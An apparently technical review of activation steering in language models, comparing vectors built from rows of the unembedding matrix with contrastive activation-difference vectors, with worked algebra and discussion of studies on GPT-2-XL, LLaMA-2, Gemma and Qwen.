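# Steering language models with unembedding directions and with contrastive activation directions

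## The two kinds of direction and what is being compared

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or editing the prompt. While the model runs, the experimenter adds a fixed vector to its intermediate activations, and the model continues from the altered values. Researchers have used the technique, also called activation engineering, to change the sentiment of a text, keep a model on topic, make it more or less sycophantic, and change which software tool it calls.

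A model's output layer holds one vector for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, so an experimenter who wants more talk of weddings can look up the vector for "wedding" and steer the model by adding it. Alternatively, the experimenter can make a vector by running the model on texts that show some behaviour and on texts that show its opposite, recording the internal activations, and subtracting one set from the other. Looking up a word takes almost no work, but it may only make the word "wedding" likelier without otherwise changing what the model does. Experiments can settle whether this is so, and whether vectors from contrasting texts do any better, but only once it is clear what each kind of vector is and what would count as doing better.

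### How a model arrives at its next word

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. GPT-2, an OpenAI model family used in many older steering experiments, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. To write a paragraph, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

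The model keeps one vector for each token position and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information between positions, while feed-forward layers work on each position separately. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative, so a steering vector added to the stream reaches the output even if no later layer reads it. This route through the residual connections alone is the direct path. Much of what follows depends on how much of a steering vector's effect comes through the direct path and how much comes from what later layers do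 with the vector.

At the top of the stack stands the unembedding matrix, W_U. It has one row per vocabulary token, and each row is as long as the residual stream (1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2). The model first rescales the last residual-stream vector, a step called normalization, and then takes its dot product with every row. The result for token *i* is its logit:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_{\text{final}})$$

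The more closely the final vector points along a token's row, the higher that token scores. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only differences between logits affect the output probabilities, so adding 1 to every logit changes none of them. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7. Elhage and colleagues point out that the name "unembedding" is a little misleading, because W_U need not be the inverse of the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors. A row of W_U represents a token as something to write next, not as something the model has just read.

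W_U is normally applied only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the normalization and W_U to a vector from a middle layer to see which tokens score highest at that point. This assumes that middle layers work in the same vector space as the output vocabulary, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes. In early layers the assumption often fails and the readout is gibberish. Even a clean readout has limits, according to *PatchLens* (2026), because a token that ranks first at layer 10 may be overwritten later, and information the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked token. Adding a row of W_U to a middle layer is like running the logit lens in reverse, and it relies on the same assumption of a shared vector space. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a correction for this, the J-lens vector, which is a token's row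 of W_U carried back to the earlier layer through the average effect of the layers in between.

### Adding a vector

The steering operation itself is one line. If *h* is the residual-stream vector at some layer and position, *v* the steering vector and α a number, the model continues with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

in place of *h*. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, show that several methods with different names all come down to this line and differ in how they obtain *v*. The hope behind it is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features such as sentiment or truthfulness as directions in activation space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, on which some features are approximately directions, from a strong one, on which nearly all are. Steering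 a particular behaviour needs only the weak version, so long as that behaviour is one of the lucky ones.

The experimenter still has to choose a layer, a set of positions and a strength. The layer determines how much of the model processes the added vector. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* that a vector added after the last layer, at the last token of the prompt, changes only the scores for the first output token. Two such vectors that yield the same first token therefore yield the same continuation. To push a model from calling one software tool towards calling another, Wu and colleagues add their vector once, at the last prompt token. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, add theirs at every position after the prompt, so that it acts again on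 each new word.

Comparisons go wrong most easily over the steering strength, α. Im and Li pick α from values between 0.5 and 3. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, report that their α is typically below 15. Comparing these numbers is not very informative, because α multiplies vectors of different lengths, and there is no reason to expect a row of W_U to be as long as a difference of activations. Comparing the two kinds of direction at equal α may just compare their lengths. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, make the same objection to α as a common scale and instead measure how far each edit moved the activation. For their layer-by-layer comparison, Wu and colleagues give all directions the same length and include a random direction as a control. Either method is adequate,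 but a study that uses neither is hard to interpret.

### Token directions

A token direction is a steering vector built from W_U. The simplest of its three forms is a single row, *v = w_i*. Adding this row to the last hidden state makes token *i* more likely almost by definition, as *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) observes.

For a topic rather than a word, one can take the mean of the rows for a list *S* of tokens:

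$$v = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, do this with phrases. They split a phrase such as "The Great Barrier Reef" into tokens, add up the tokens' vectors from W_U and add the total to the output of an attention layer in the middle of GPT-2. Using the sum instead of the mean makes no difference if α is free to vary, and the order of the tokens doesn't affect the vector. A program can also produce the word list. In *LocUS* (2026), the program scores each word by how much more often it occurs in texts with a given property than in texts without it, does the same in the other direction, and keeps the top 70 words from each side, about 140 in total. For about a third of the cases in one set of experiments, the researchers then removed words that were too generic by hand. The method uses the listed words' W_U vectors to span a subspace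 instead of averaging them.

The third form is the difference of two rows, *v = w_a − w_b*, which raises token *a* relative to token *b* and cancels whatever the two rows share. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) provides a theory for this form. A concept has a linear representation in the unembedding space if the differences for all pairs of tokens that differ only in that concept point the same way. For gender, such pairs would include "king" and "queen", or "uncle" and "aunt". When this holds, the direction from one pair also applies to the others, so the case for calling it a concept direction is much stronger than for a single row.

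Bhalla and colleagues use W_U to convert an activation into logits, set the chosen token's logit to a multiple of the largest one, and map the edited logits back to an activation with a pseudo-inverse, the closest thing to an inverse that a matrix of this shape has. This edit generally differs from adding the token's raw row of W_U, so their results are only indirect evidence about steering with raw rows.

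None of these constructions requires running the model on any examples, and of the four interpretability methods that Bhalla and colleagues compare, the logit lens is the only one that needs no training data. But they do require words that represent the concept. These are easy to find for weddings or coral reefs, but much harder to find for a trait like sycophancy, which shows in what a model agrees to and has no obvious vocabulary. A word list built the way *LocUS* builds one solves this problem, but it requires two sets of contrasting text, which token directions were supposed to make unnecessary.

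### Contrastive directions

A contrastive direction is a difference of activations. Given *N* prompts $x_i$, each with one ending $y_i^+$ that shows the behaviour and one ending $y_i^-$ that shows its opposite, and writing $a_\ell$ for the residual stream at layer ℓ, the usual formula is

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_\ell(x_i, y_i^{+}) - a_\ell(x_i, y_i^{-})\right]$$

Panickssery and colleagues compute a vector for corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction or modification, from questions with two possible answers. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang, where option A is to consent and option B is to refuse. They run the model on the question once with "A" as the answer and once with "B", record the residual stream at the answer letter, and subtract one recording from the other. The vector is the average of these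 differences over many questions. Other studies average the residual stream over all the tokens of a longer answer, which *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes as the standard recipe. Turner and colleagues use only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate".

Im and Li prove that the mean difference is the single vector that, when added to each negative activation, minimizes the average squared distance to its positive partner, $\mathbb{E}\|h_+ - h_- - v\|^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives $v = \mathbb{E}[h_+ - h_-]$. This result concerns distances between activations and guarantees nothing about what the model will write. Im and Li also note that the vector that is best on average can be poor for a particular example.

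Contrastive directions also take little compute or data. Panickssery and colleagues need less than five minutes on one GPU per vector, and Wu and colleagues use two or three example requests per tool. But the method assumes that the two sets of prompts differ only in the intended respect. Panickssery and colleagues hold the question fixed and vary only the answer so that everything else cancels. Yet they also find that the activations always separate according to whether the letter was A or B. If the corrigible answer were labeled A more often than B, the average difference would encode the letter A as well as corrigibility.

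A contrastive direction can also pick up the specific words used to build it. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but they are also different words, and subtracting their activations does not separate the two differences. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* reports that the tokens nearest to a steering vector are often words for the concept it is meant to represent. So a contrastive direction may contain a token direction. In the extreme case, which *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* calls a "matched" concept, the concept has the same direction in the unembedding space and in the space of the model's activations. For a perfectly matched concept, the choice between the two constructions would hardly matter, at least at the last layer.

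### The question in testable form

Token inflation here means that a vector raises the probability of particular output words without changing behaviour more widely. A vector that does only this should affect only the listed words and their near neighbours in W_U. A vector that changes behaviour should also affect synonyms that are not on the list, the same idea in other languages, sentences written well after the first affected word, and decisions that the model can express without using the words.

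Panickssery and colleagues ask their model what it thinks of eating only dessert. If we steered the model with a token direction for agreement, built from "yes", "great" and "absolutely", and the only effect was token inflation, we would expect the answer to use more of these words but still warn against the diet. A sycophantic model would endorse the diet, whatever words it used. If the question were multiple choice and the model could answer only with a letter, inflating "yes" would not help, so any shift towards the sycophantic letter would have to come from some other change in the computation.

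Real experiments separate the two hypotheses less cleanly than this, partly because many studies count words. Turner and colleagues, for example, track nine words, including "bride", "groom" and "honeymoon", to see whether a vector makes GPT-2-XL write about weddings. The count would go up under either hypothesis.

A model's output becomes part of its input, so a steering vector that only makes one word more likely can still change later sentences, because the model continues sensibly from that word. Wu and colleagues controlled for this. When steering successfully switched the tool being called, some models also adapted the call's arguments to the new tool. The arguments adapted in much the same way when the researchers wrote the new tool's name into the output without steering. Changes in later text are therefore much weaker evidence that steering had a deeper effect, unless someone has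 checked what the word does on its own.

The third difficulty is the phrase "near neighbours". When Sakarvadia and colleagues add the vector for "The Great Barrier Reef" to a prompt about the coast on which the world's largest coral reef system lies, the probability of "Australia" rises by 189 per cent. "Australia" is not among the injected words, so the effect seems to spread to related words. But the increase is relative, and the starting probabilities are low. GPT-2 Small gives the right answer an average probability of 0.087 on the hand-written prompts of this type. Random common words did worse than the chosen phrases and mostly lowered the probability of the right answer, so the effect depends on which words are injected. Still, the rows for "Reef" and "Australia" may already point in similar directions, in which case the direct path could raise "Australia" without any contribution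 from later layers. Testing this requires knowing what the direct path alone predicts.

Researchers mostly rely on three measures. The first is the logit difference, which is the score of one answer minus the score of another, such as two tool names or the letters A and B. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For free text, a person or a second model grades how much of the behaviour the steered model's output shows. Panickssery and colleagues use GPT-4 to do this on a scale from 1 to 10. Researchers measure damage to the writing with a coherence grade, which for Bhalla and colleagues covers grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt, or with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a scoring model is choosing among at each step. The crudest kind of token inflation can score as fluent on perplexity, because a text that repeats "wedding"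 forty times is easy to predict.

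## What the algebra predicts when a token direction is added

Simple algebra on W_U shows how much the direct path alone would have raised "Australia" when Sakarvadia and colleagues injected "The Great Barrier Reef". It also predicts the side effects of adding a token direction and shows where a contrastive direction could do better.

### Steering at the last layer

Suppose we add α times the row for token *s* to the last residual-stream vector, and leave the final normalization aside for the moment. The logit of any token *t* becomes

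$$z_t' = w_t \cdot (h + \alpha w_s) = z_t + \alpha\,(w_t \cdot w_s)$$

Adding α*w_s* to *h* changes each token's logit by an amount that does not depend on *h*, so the change is the same for every prompt. The logit of token *s* rises by α times the squared length of *w_s*. Every other token's logit changes by α times the dot product of its own row with *w_s*, so the side effects can be calculated from the unembedding rows before the model is run.

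An example model has a vocabulary of four words and a residual stream of two numbers. Its unembedding rows are "happy" (1, 0), "glad" (0.8, 0.6), "sad" (−0.8, 0.6) and "the" (0, 1), and its residual stream before steering is *h* = (0, 1). The table gives the probabilities before steering, after adding twice the row for "happy", and after adding twice the difference "happy" − "sad". The last column uses the difference shortened to the length of the vector in the third column.

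| Token | Before | 2 × happy | 2 × (happy − sad) | Difference at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| glad | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| sad | 0.25 | 0.02 | under 0.01 | 0.02 |
| the | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Adding the row for "happy" at α = 2 leaves "glad" as the most likely token. The logit for "happy" rises by 2 and the logit for "glad" by only 1.6, but "glad" started 0.6 ahead. The logit for "the" doesn't change, but its probability falls by more than half because the four probabilities must sum to one. In this example "happy" overtakes "glad" once α passes 3, but this isn't guaranteed with a real matrix. If the row for "glad" were twice as long, its dot product with "happy" would be 1.6, and "glad" would gain more than "happy" at every positive α.

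A rise in synonyms is weaker evidence of a wider change in behaviour than it looks. "Glad" can rise even though it was never on the list and no later layers process the added direction. A synonym counts as evidence only if it rises by more than α times the dot product of its row and the added token's row. For "Australia", the predicted rise is α times the dot product of its row with the sum of the injected phrase's rows, and only a rise beyond that has to come from the later layers.

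Adding the difference happy − sad changes each logit by α(w_t·w_happy − w_t·w_sad), and "happy" now ranks highest. Much of the jump to 0.69 comes from the difference vector being 1.9 times as long as the row for "happy", but the order of the two words is still reversed when the vectors have equal length. Subtracting "sad" also lowers the logit of "the", a word unrelated to mood, because its row resembles the row for "sad" in the second coordinate.

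In its simplest form, normalization divides the final vector by a measure of its length, which scales all the logits by the same factor. This changes the gaps between tokens but not the ranking that the formula gives, so the argument still holds.

### Contrastive directions at the same place

Nothing in the derivation requires the added vector to be a row of W_U. Any vector *v* added after the last layer changes token *t*'s logit by α(w_t·v), so a contrastive direction at this point is also a fixed list of bonuses and penalties, one per token. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, study a simplified model that lets us read off the list. Their model has no layers between the context vector and W_U, and no normalization. A logit is then a log-probability plus a constant that all tokens share, so subtracting the mean vector of the negative contexts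 from that of the positive ones gives token *t* the bonus

$$M(t) = \operatorname{mean}_{+}\log p(t \mid c) - \operatorname{mean}_{-}\log p(t \mid c)$$

again up to a shared constant. In other words, the contrastive direction favours the words that the model already found likelier after the positive prompts. A token direction favours words whose rows resemble the chosen row. The two lists may differ a great deal, and the contrastive one is probably the better guide to how people write when they are happy, but both are biases on the next word. Any difference in kind between the two constructions has to come from layers that run after the injection.

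Stronger steering does not make every favoured word likelier, either. Writing $b_t$ for token *t*'s bonus, the standard derivative of the softmax gives

$$\frac{dp_t}{d\alpha} = p_t\Big(b_t - \sum_j p_j b_j\Big)$$

A token's probability rises only while its bonus exceeds the probability-weighted average of all bonuses. That average rises as the favoured tokens gain probability, and it eventually exceeds the bonus of every token except the most favoured. When the row for "happy" is added, the probability of "glad" peaks at 0.47 near α = 2.5 and then declines. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall in this way in their simplified model, with tokens outside the target concept peaking earlier than tokens inside it. They observe the same pattern in eleven language models of up to 8 billion parameters. A researcher who counts words from a fixed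 list may therefore see the count fall even as α increases.

### Changing one concept and leaving the others alone

The row difference queen − king may also affect the language of the next word or whether it begins with a capital. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) ask which vector would change gender alone. They first note that a concept can have one direction in the unembedding space and another in the space of final context vectors. The unembedding direction, *r*, is what matching row differences share. The context direction, *c*, is the difference between the vectors of two contexts that lead the model to predict different genders but are otherwise alike, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,".

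Park and colleagues prove that *r* is the direction for measuring the concept and *c* is the direction for changing it. If the next word must be either "king" or "queen", the log-odds between them are proportional to *r·h*. The vector to add must have a positive dot product with *r* and a zero dot product with the unembedding direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender, which Park and colleagues call causally separable. Gender and English-to-French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be changed from English into both French and Russian at once.

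The row difference usually fails the second condition. Suppose the rows are king (0, 0), queen (1, 0), King (0.6, 0.8) and Queen (1.6, 0.8). The gender direction is (1, 0) and the capitalization direction is (0.6, 0.8). Adding the gender direction raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but also raises the log-odds of "King" over "king" by 0.6. Adding (0.8, −0.6), which has the same length, raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 0.8 without affecting capitalization.

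Finding *c* directly would require pairs of contexts that differ in one concept and nothing else, which are hard to come by. Park and colleagues compute it from the row difference instead:

$$c = \mathrm{Cov}(w)^{-1}\, r$$

Here Cov(*w*) is the covariance matrix of the rows, with each token in the vocabulary counted once. It measures how widely the rows spread in each direction and which coordinates vary together, and multiplying by its inverse removes the overlap between concepts. In the four-word example the formula gives (4, −3), which is five times the correct vector (0.8, −0.6). The formula assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept gives no information about its value on a separable one. Knowing that a word is French, for instance, barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. The same matrix defines what Park and colleagues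 call the causal inner product, $r^\top \mathrm{Cov}(w)^{-1} r'$, under which separable concepts are at right angles. Their theorem allows a family of such products, and they use the simplest because they have no principle for picking one.

They also give a more basic reason to distrust the ordinary dot product between rows. Multiply every row by an invertible matrix *A* and every context vector by the inverse transpose of *A*. All logits stay the same:

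$$(A w_t)\cdot(A^{-\top} h) = w_t \cdot h$$

The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both versions. But the side effect of a token direction changes from w_t·w_s to (Aw_t)·(Aw_s), so two models with identical outputs can respond differently to the same token's direction. A contrastive direction is a difference of context vectors and transforms as they do, so its effect is the same in both versions, as is the effect of the corrected vector *c*. This invariance is the best theoretical argument for contrastive directions, at least at the last layer. How much freedom of this kind to allow is an open question, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

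Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 32,000 tokens, using word pairs for 27 concepts. They left out words like "princess", which has no row of its own because the model splits it into "prin" and "cess". The row differences pointed in a common direction for every concept except the one that links a thing to its parts, such as "bus" and "seats". They also compared the causal inner product with the ordinary one. The ordinary dot product between two concepts' directions is the direct-path side effect of one on the other, so this comparison shows what raw row differences would do. In LLaMA-2, most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular even under the ordinary product, which surprised the researchers. But the direction from common to rare words had large dot products with many unrelated concepts, so adding some raw row differences would also shift how rare the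 model's words are. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary product did not capture meaning. Park and colleagues suspect this is because Gemma uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to write them out.

The steering test used fifteen sentence openings after which "king" was the most likely next word, and added the corrected vector *c* at strengths up to 0.4. The gender vector raised "queen" relative to "king" without changing "King" relative to "king". The capitalization vector raised "King" but not "queen" relative to "king", and the French-to-Spanish vector changed neither. With the gender vector, "queen" became the most likely word after "Long live the", and "king" dropped out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word was "her" at strength 0.2 and "woman" at 0.3 and above. The ungrammatical "usually a her" is the sort of error to expect when a vector raises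 feminine words in general and no later layer can correct the grammar.

This test is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears. At the last layer, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" change by α times *c*·(w_queen − w_king), which is the same for all fifteen openings. The test therefore checks how the rows of W_U lie relative to each other and hardly involves the model's processing of text. The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles Park and colleagues found occur practically everywhere, even where they should not. If that is correct, finding no side effect on a few chosen word pairs is poor evidence that the correction has isolated a concept. Later work still uses the standard behind the test. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) adopts a definition under which a direction represents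 an attribute only if adding it leaves all separable attributes unchanged.

### Why the two spaces may line up

For a "matched" concept, *r* and *c* are parallel, so the raw row difference needs no correction. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* gives a reason to expect training to move concepts towards this state. In its model of language, a context determines some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. If the context fixes a concept as "female", the word "king" should have a probability of zero. Softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps increasing the dot product between the context difference *a* and the row difference *b*. On a loss of the form $e^{-a\cdot b}$, each step of gradient descent moves *a* along *b* and *b* along *a*, so the two vectors become more alike and, in the limit, point in the same direction.

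The proof covers only this part of the training problem and assumes that the vectors start out perpendicular and equal in length. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between the two kinds of difference was between 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 means parallel. For LLaMA-2, the researchers compared the differences between sentences and their translations with the row differences for translated words. The French-to-Spanish sentence difference was closer to the French-to-Spanish word difference than to unrelated concepts, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. So a raw row difference in a real model seems to contain part of the vector we want, mixed with something else.

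### Losing probability to unrelated words

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the earlier test for relying on logit differences, because "King" and "king" can keep the same probability ratio while both lose most of their probability to a third word. After "He is my", a change of gender should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. Adding a probe vector (one whose dot product with *h* predicts the concept) often raises the probability of "friend" as well.

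Their alternative, dual steering, works with the average of all rows weighted by the model's current probabilities, $\phi(h) = \sum_t p_t w_t$, and moves this average along the probe vector β. In practice the program takes small steps in *h*, each of which solves

$$\mathrm{Cov}_p(w)\,\Delta h = \varepsilon\,\beta$$

The method again uses the inverse covariance of 2023, but weights each row by its current probability, and the program has to recompute the matrix at every step. When the model is almost certain of the next word, only a few rows have much weight and the equation may have no solution, so the researchers add a small constant to the diagonal. They prove that this path leads to the vector whose output distribution diverges least from the original, among all vectors that reach a given score on the probe. If they also assume that the concept's probabilities can be separated from everything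 else, the change to off-target words is also the smallest possible.

One experiment steered Gemma-3-4B's next word after "what it costs US taxpayers to build and" towards a third-person verb. Plain addition gave substantial probability to "to" along the way, whereas dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" to "maintains". Dual steering also disturbed unrelated tokens less than plain addition did for the other concepts tested.

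Park, Nief and colleagues built their probe vectors in two ways. The first was the mean difference between context vectors, which is a contrastive direction at the last layer. The second was the mean difference between the weighted averages φ. This is a combination of rows of W_U, so it amounts to a token direction whose words and weights come from the model's own predictions. Plain addition of the second kind distorted the off-target distribution. Plain addition of the first kind kept the total probability of the concept's word pairs steady for several concepts, although it still reshuffled the ranking of other tokens. This is what we would expect from the argument about the matrix *A*. The experiments cover a handful of concepts that single words can express, such as verb endings and English versus French, and the researchers leave steering at earlier layers to future work.

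### Steering at a middle layer

Most experimenters add their vector somewhere in the middle of the model. The last residual-stream vector is then

$$h_{\text{final}}' = h_{\text{final}} + \alpha v + \Delta(\alpha)$$

where Δ(α) is the change in what the later layers write, now that they have a different input. Before normalization, token *t*'s logit changes by α(w_t·v) through the direct path and by w_t·Δ(α) through the later layers. The first term is the one from the last layer, unaltered.

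The second term could be large or small and could have either sign. Each later layer reads the residual stream through its own weight matrices, and training doesn't force a layer that responds to weddings to detect them along the output row for "wedding". If the layer reads the topic along a direction perpendicular to that row, adding the token direction won't affect the layer's response and will act only through the direct path. For small α the response is roughly linear, Δ(α) ≈ α*Jv*, where *J* holds the derivatives of the later layers' output with respect to their input. The most efficient vector for raising token *t* is then $(I + J)^\top w_t$ rather than $w_t$, which is why the J-lens maps the row back through an average Jacobian.

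A contrastive direction is computed from activations that the later layers receive when the model processes the two kinds of text. If those layers respond differently to the two kinds, the differences between the activations must contain the information they use, though averaging may lose some of it when it varies between examples. The average difference can also include much that the layers ignore. A row of W_U is not computed from these activations, so there is even less assurance that it contains information the later layers use.

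### Very strong steering

At extreme strengths the distinction disappears. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α grows, the steered logits of a transformer approach

$$\mathrm{norm}(v)\,W_U^{\top}$$

which is the logit lens applied to the steering vector itself. Each later layer normalizes its input before reading it, so its output stays within bounds however large α becomes. The added vector has no such bound and eventually swamps everything else in the stream, including whatever came from the prompt. The final normalization then removes the vector's length and leaves only its direction. The proof needs normalization at these points and a non-zero vector at every token position. Where the vector came from makes no difference, so a contrastive direction turns into a token bias in this limit just as surely as a row of W_U does. The bias need not make any one word certain. In the four-word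 example, with normalization included, steering along "happy" without limit gives "happy" 0.48, "glad" 0.36, "the" 0.12 and "sad" 0.04.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues looked at the limit with contrastive vectors for twelve concepts, mostly added at middle layers with α = 200. The top tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "cardiovascular" and "diagnostic" for medicine. For sycophancy, which seemed to have no vocabulary of its own, they included "superior", "brilliant", "admiring" and "absolutely". The vectors came from texts in which a model was told to speak as the concept personified and to make it unmistakable, so the texts probably contained many such words. Vectors added at early layers produced less relevant tokens, which is consistent with the logit lens working poorly at those layers.

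The theorem does not establish how large α must be for the limit to be a good approximation, and the value of 200 used in these experiments may not suit vectors of other lengths. It does suggest that results at high strength, where fluency suffers anyway, are the least informative about whether a vector changes behaviour. The study's measurements have a related weakness, because a second model judged whether each steered text expressed the concept and was told to accept any linked word, even in a sentence that made no sense. Measured concept presence would rise in much the same way if the vectors only made linked tokens more likely.

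### A trained vector that turns out to be a word

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) provides a test of how much a bias on particular tokens can achieve. The researchers trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers to mathematics problems and keeping its weights fixed. They used no word lists or contrasting prompts to make the vectors, so nothing in the method favours readable tokens. They trained one vector at a time, each at a single layer, in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, and measured accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

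In the Qwen model, the vector for the last layer alone closed more than half the accuracy gap between the base model and the fully trained one. It promoted the token "To" most, and its cosine similarity with that token's unembedding row was 0.37. Sinii and colleagues added the vector at every generation step, but the largest increases in probability came at the first word of the answer. Adding a fixed amount to a token's logit multiplies its odds by the same factor at every position, so the probability of "To" changes little where it was already close to zero. When they left the vector out and appended "To" to each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

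Most of this vector's benefit came from one opening word, presumably because an answer that begins with "To" tends to continue as a worked solution. The vector worked through token inflation, but the improvement was real, and a benchmark score alone would not have shown which word was responsible. The Llama result is weaker. The last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap and did not closely resemble any single row, with a highest cosine of 0.12. It mainly promoted "Step" as the first word. Adding "Step" to the prompt also helped, and it helped more than the vector did when the model always chose its most likely token. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbs later words, where promoting "Step" doesn't help.

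The vector for the second-to-last layer improved Qwen's accuracy more than the last-layer vector did. When it bypassed the final layer, its effect was comparable to that of the last-layer vector. When it bypassed only the attention part of that layer, more than half the gain remained, so the feed-forward part accounted for most of the additional improvement. This vector still promoted "To", but it also made the model write "calculations" in places where it would have written "solution", which may have kept the model from ending too soon.

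Vectors from still earlier layers shifted the final residual-stream vector in similar average directions, with cosines of at least 0.75 between them, but their cosine with the last-layer vector's shift was only about 0.21. They achieved similar accuracy without reproducing the last-layer vector's bias towards an opening word. Sinii and colleagues also traced each early vector's effect through the later layers and found it nearly perpendicular to the vectors they had trained for those layers. Even for the same task and model, the right direction at one layer was therefore a poor guide to the right direction at another. This is a reason to doubt that adding rows of the output matrix in the middle of the model will work well.

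## Experiments that steer with both kinds of direction

Few researchers have added both a token-based vector and an activation-based vector to the same model and compared the effects. Four studies come close. The contrastive direction worked better in three of them, and an edit made through the unembedding matrix W_U worked better in the fourth. The difference in results seems to depend less on the models than on how the researchers built the token vector and defined success.

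### An embedding difference in the middle of GPT-2-XL

The trained vectors of Sinii and colleagues gave a reason to expect that adding rows of the output matrix in a middle layer would have little steering effect. Turner and colleagues came close to testing this directly, although they were asking whether their contrastive vectors work by token injection, meaning that adding the vector for "wedding" has the same effect as putting the word in the prompt. The model would then process "I love you because" as if it read "wedding love you because". If token injection were the full explanation, the layers below the injection point would contribute nothing, and a word's input embedding would steer as well as an activation from layer 20.

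Turner and colleagues tested "Anger" minus "Calm", adding the difference at layer 20 of the model's 48 with a multiplier of 10. When they used activations recorded at layer 20, the model completed "I think you're" with a string of obscene insults. They then replaced this with the difference between the two words' input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, still adding it at layer 20. The completion now began "a little bit of a liar" and continued mildly about never having had to pay for anything. They judged the effect on anger to be very small at most.

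GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its unembedding W_U, so the embedding of "Anger" minus the embedding of "Calm" is also a token direction of the form *w_a − w_b*. (The final normalization also rescales each coordinate, so the direction that determines the difference between the two tokens' logits is slightly different.) The experiment therefore also tested a token direction at a middle layer, where it performed badly.

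The comparison was uneven, however. Residual stream vectors in GPT-2-XL are much shorter at the bottom of the model than at layer 20, and Turner and colleagues found a large jump in length between layers 0 and 2. Multiplying both steering vectors by 10 therefore gave the embedding difference a much weaker push.

Another problem is that their method adds the vector only at some positions of the prompt. In their worked example these are the first positions, so the vector for "wedding" is added at the "I" of "I love dogs". The model's predictions at those positions don't affect the completion, because the prompt already supplies the next words. If the anger vector was added at the same place, it could not have affected the completion through the direct path, but only through later attention layers that carried its effect to the positions where the model generates words. The weak result suggests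 that those layers picked up little from the embedding difference. It doesn't show what the same vector would have done if it had been added at the positions where the model generates words.

Turner and colleagues also tried activations from just before layer 2, again adding them at layer 20. The completions became noticeably angrier, though some samples were insults and others included the line "you're a very nice person". The effect was larger than with the embeddings and smaller than with the usual vector. They conclude that layers 0 and 1 contribute substantially to the steering effect. This may be right, but the layer-2 vector is also longer than the embedding difference, and the experiment doesn't show whether the larger effect came from the added length or from the processing in those layers. They also judged anger by reading samples, not by computing a score.

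Another of their experiments suggests what a token direction can do when the early layers process it. They added the vector for "weddings" minus a blank at each layer in turn, with a multiplier of 1, and checked the completions for wedding words. The vector worked even at the first layer, but it worked best at layer 6, where more than 90 per cent of completions contained wedding words, against about 2 per cent without steering. At the first layer this vector is just an embedding difference, and hence a token direction in GPT-2-XL. It probably works there because the model processes it as part of the prompt. This is token injection, which does not depend on the embeddings' role in the output layer.

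Turner and colleagues measured how well GPT-2-XL predicted web text with the contrastive vector for weddings added at layer 16, and compared this with putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence. On wedding-related sentences, the vector reduced perplexity to 0.875 of its normal value and the extra word reduced it to 0.890. On unrelated sentences, the vector left perplexity almost unchanged, at 0.994, but the extra word raised it to 1.132. This increase can't be explained simply by the extra word having a stronger effect overall, since the two methods helped about equally on wedding text.

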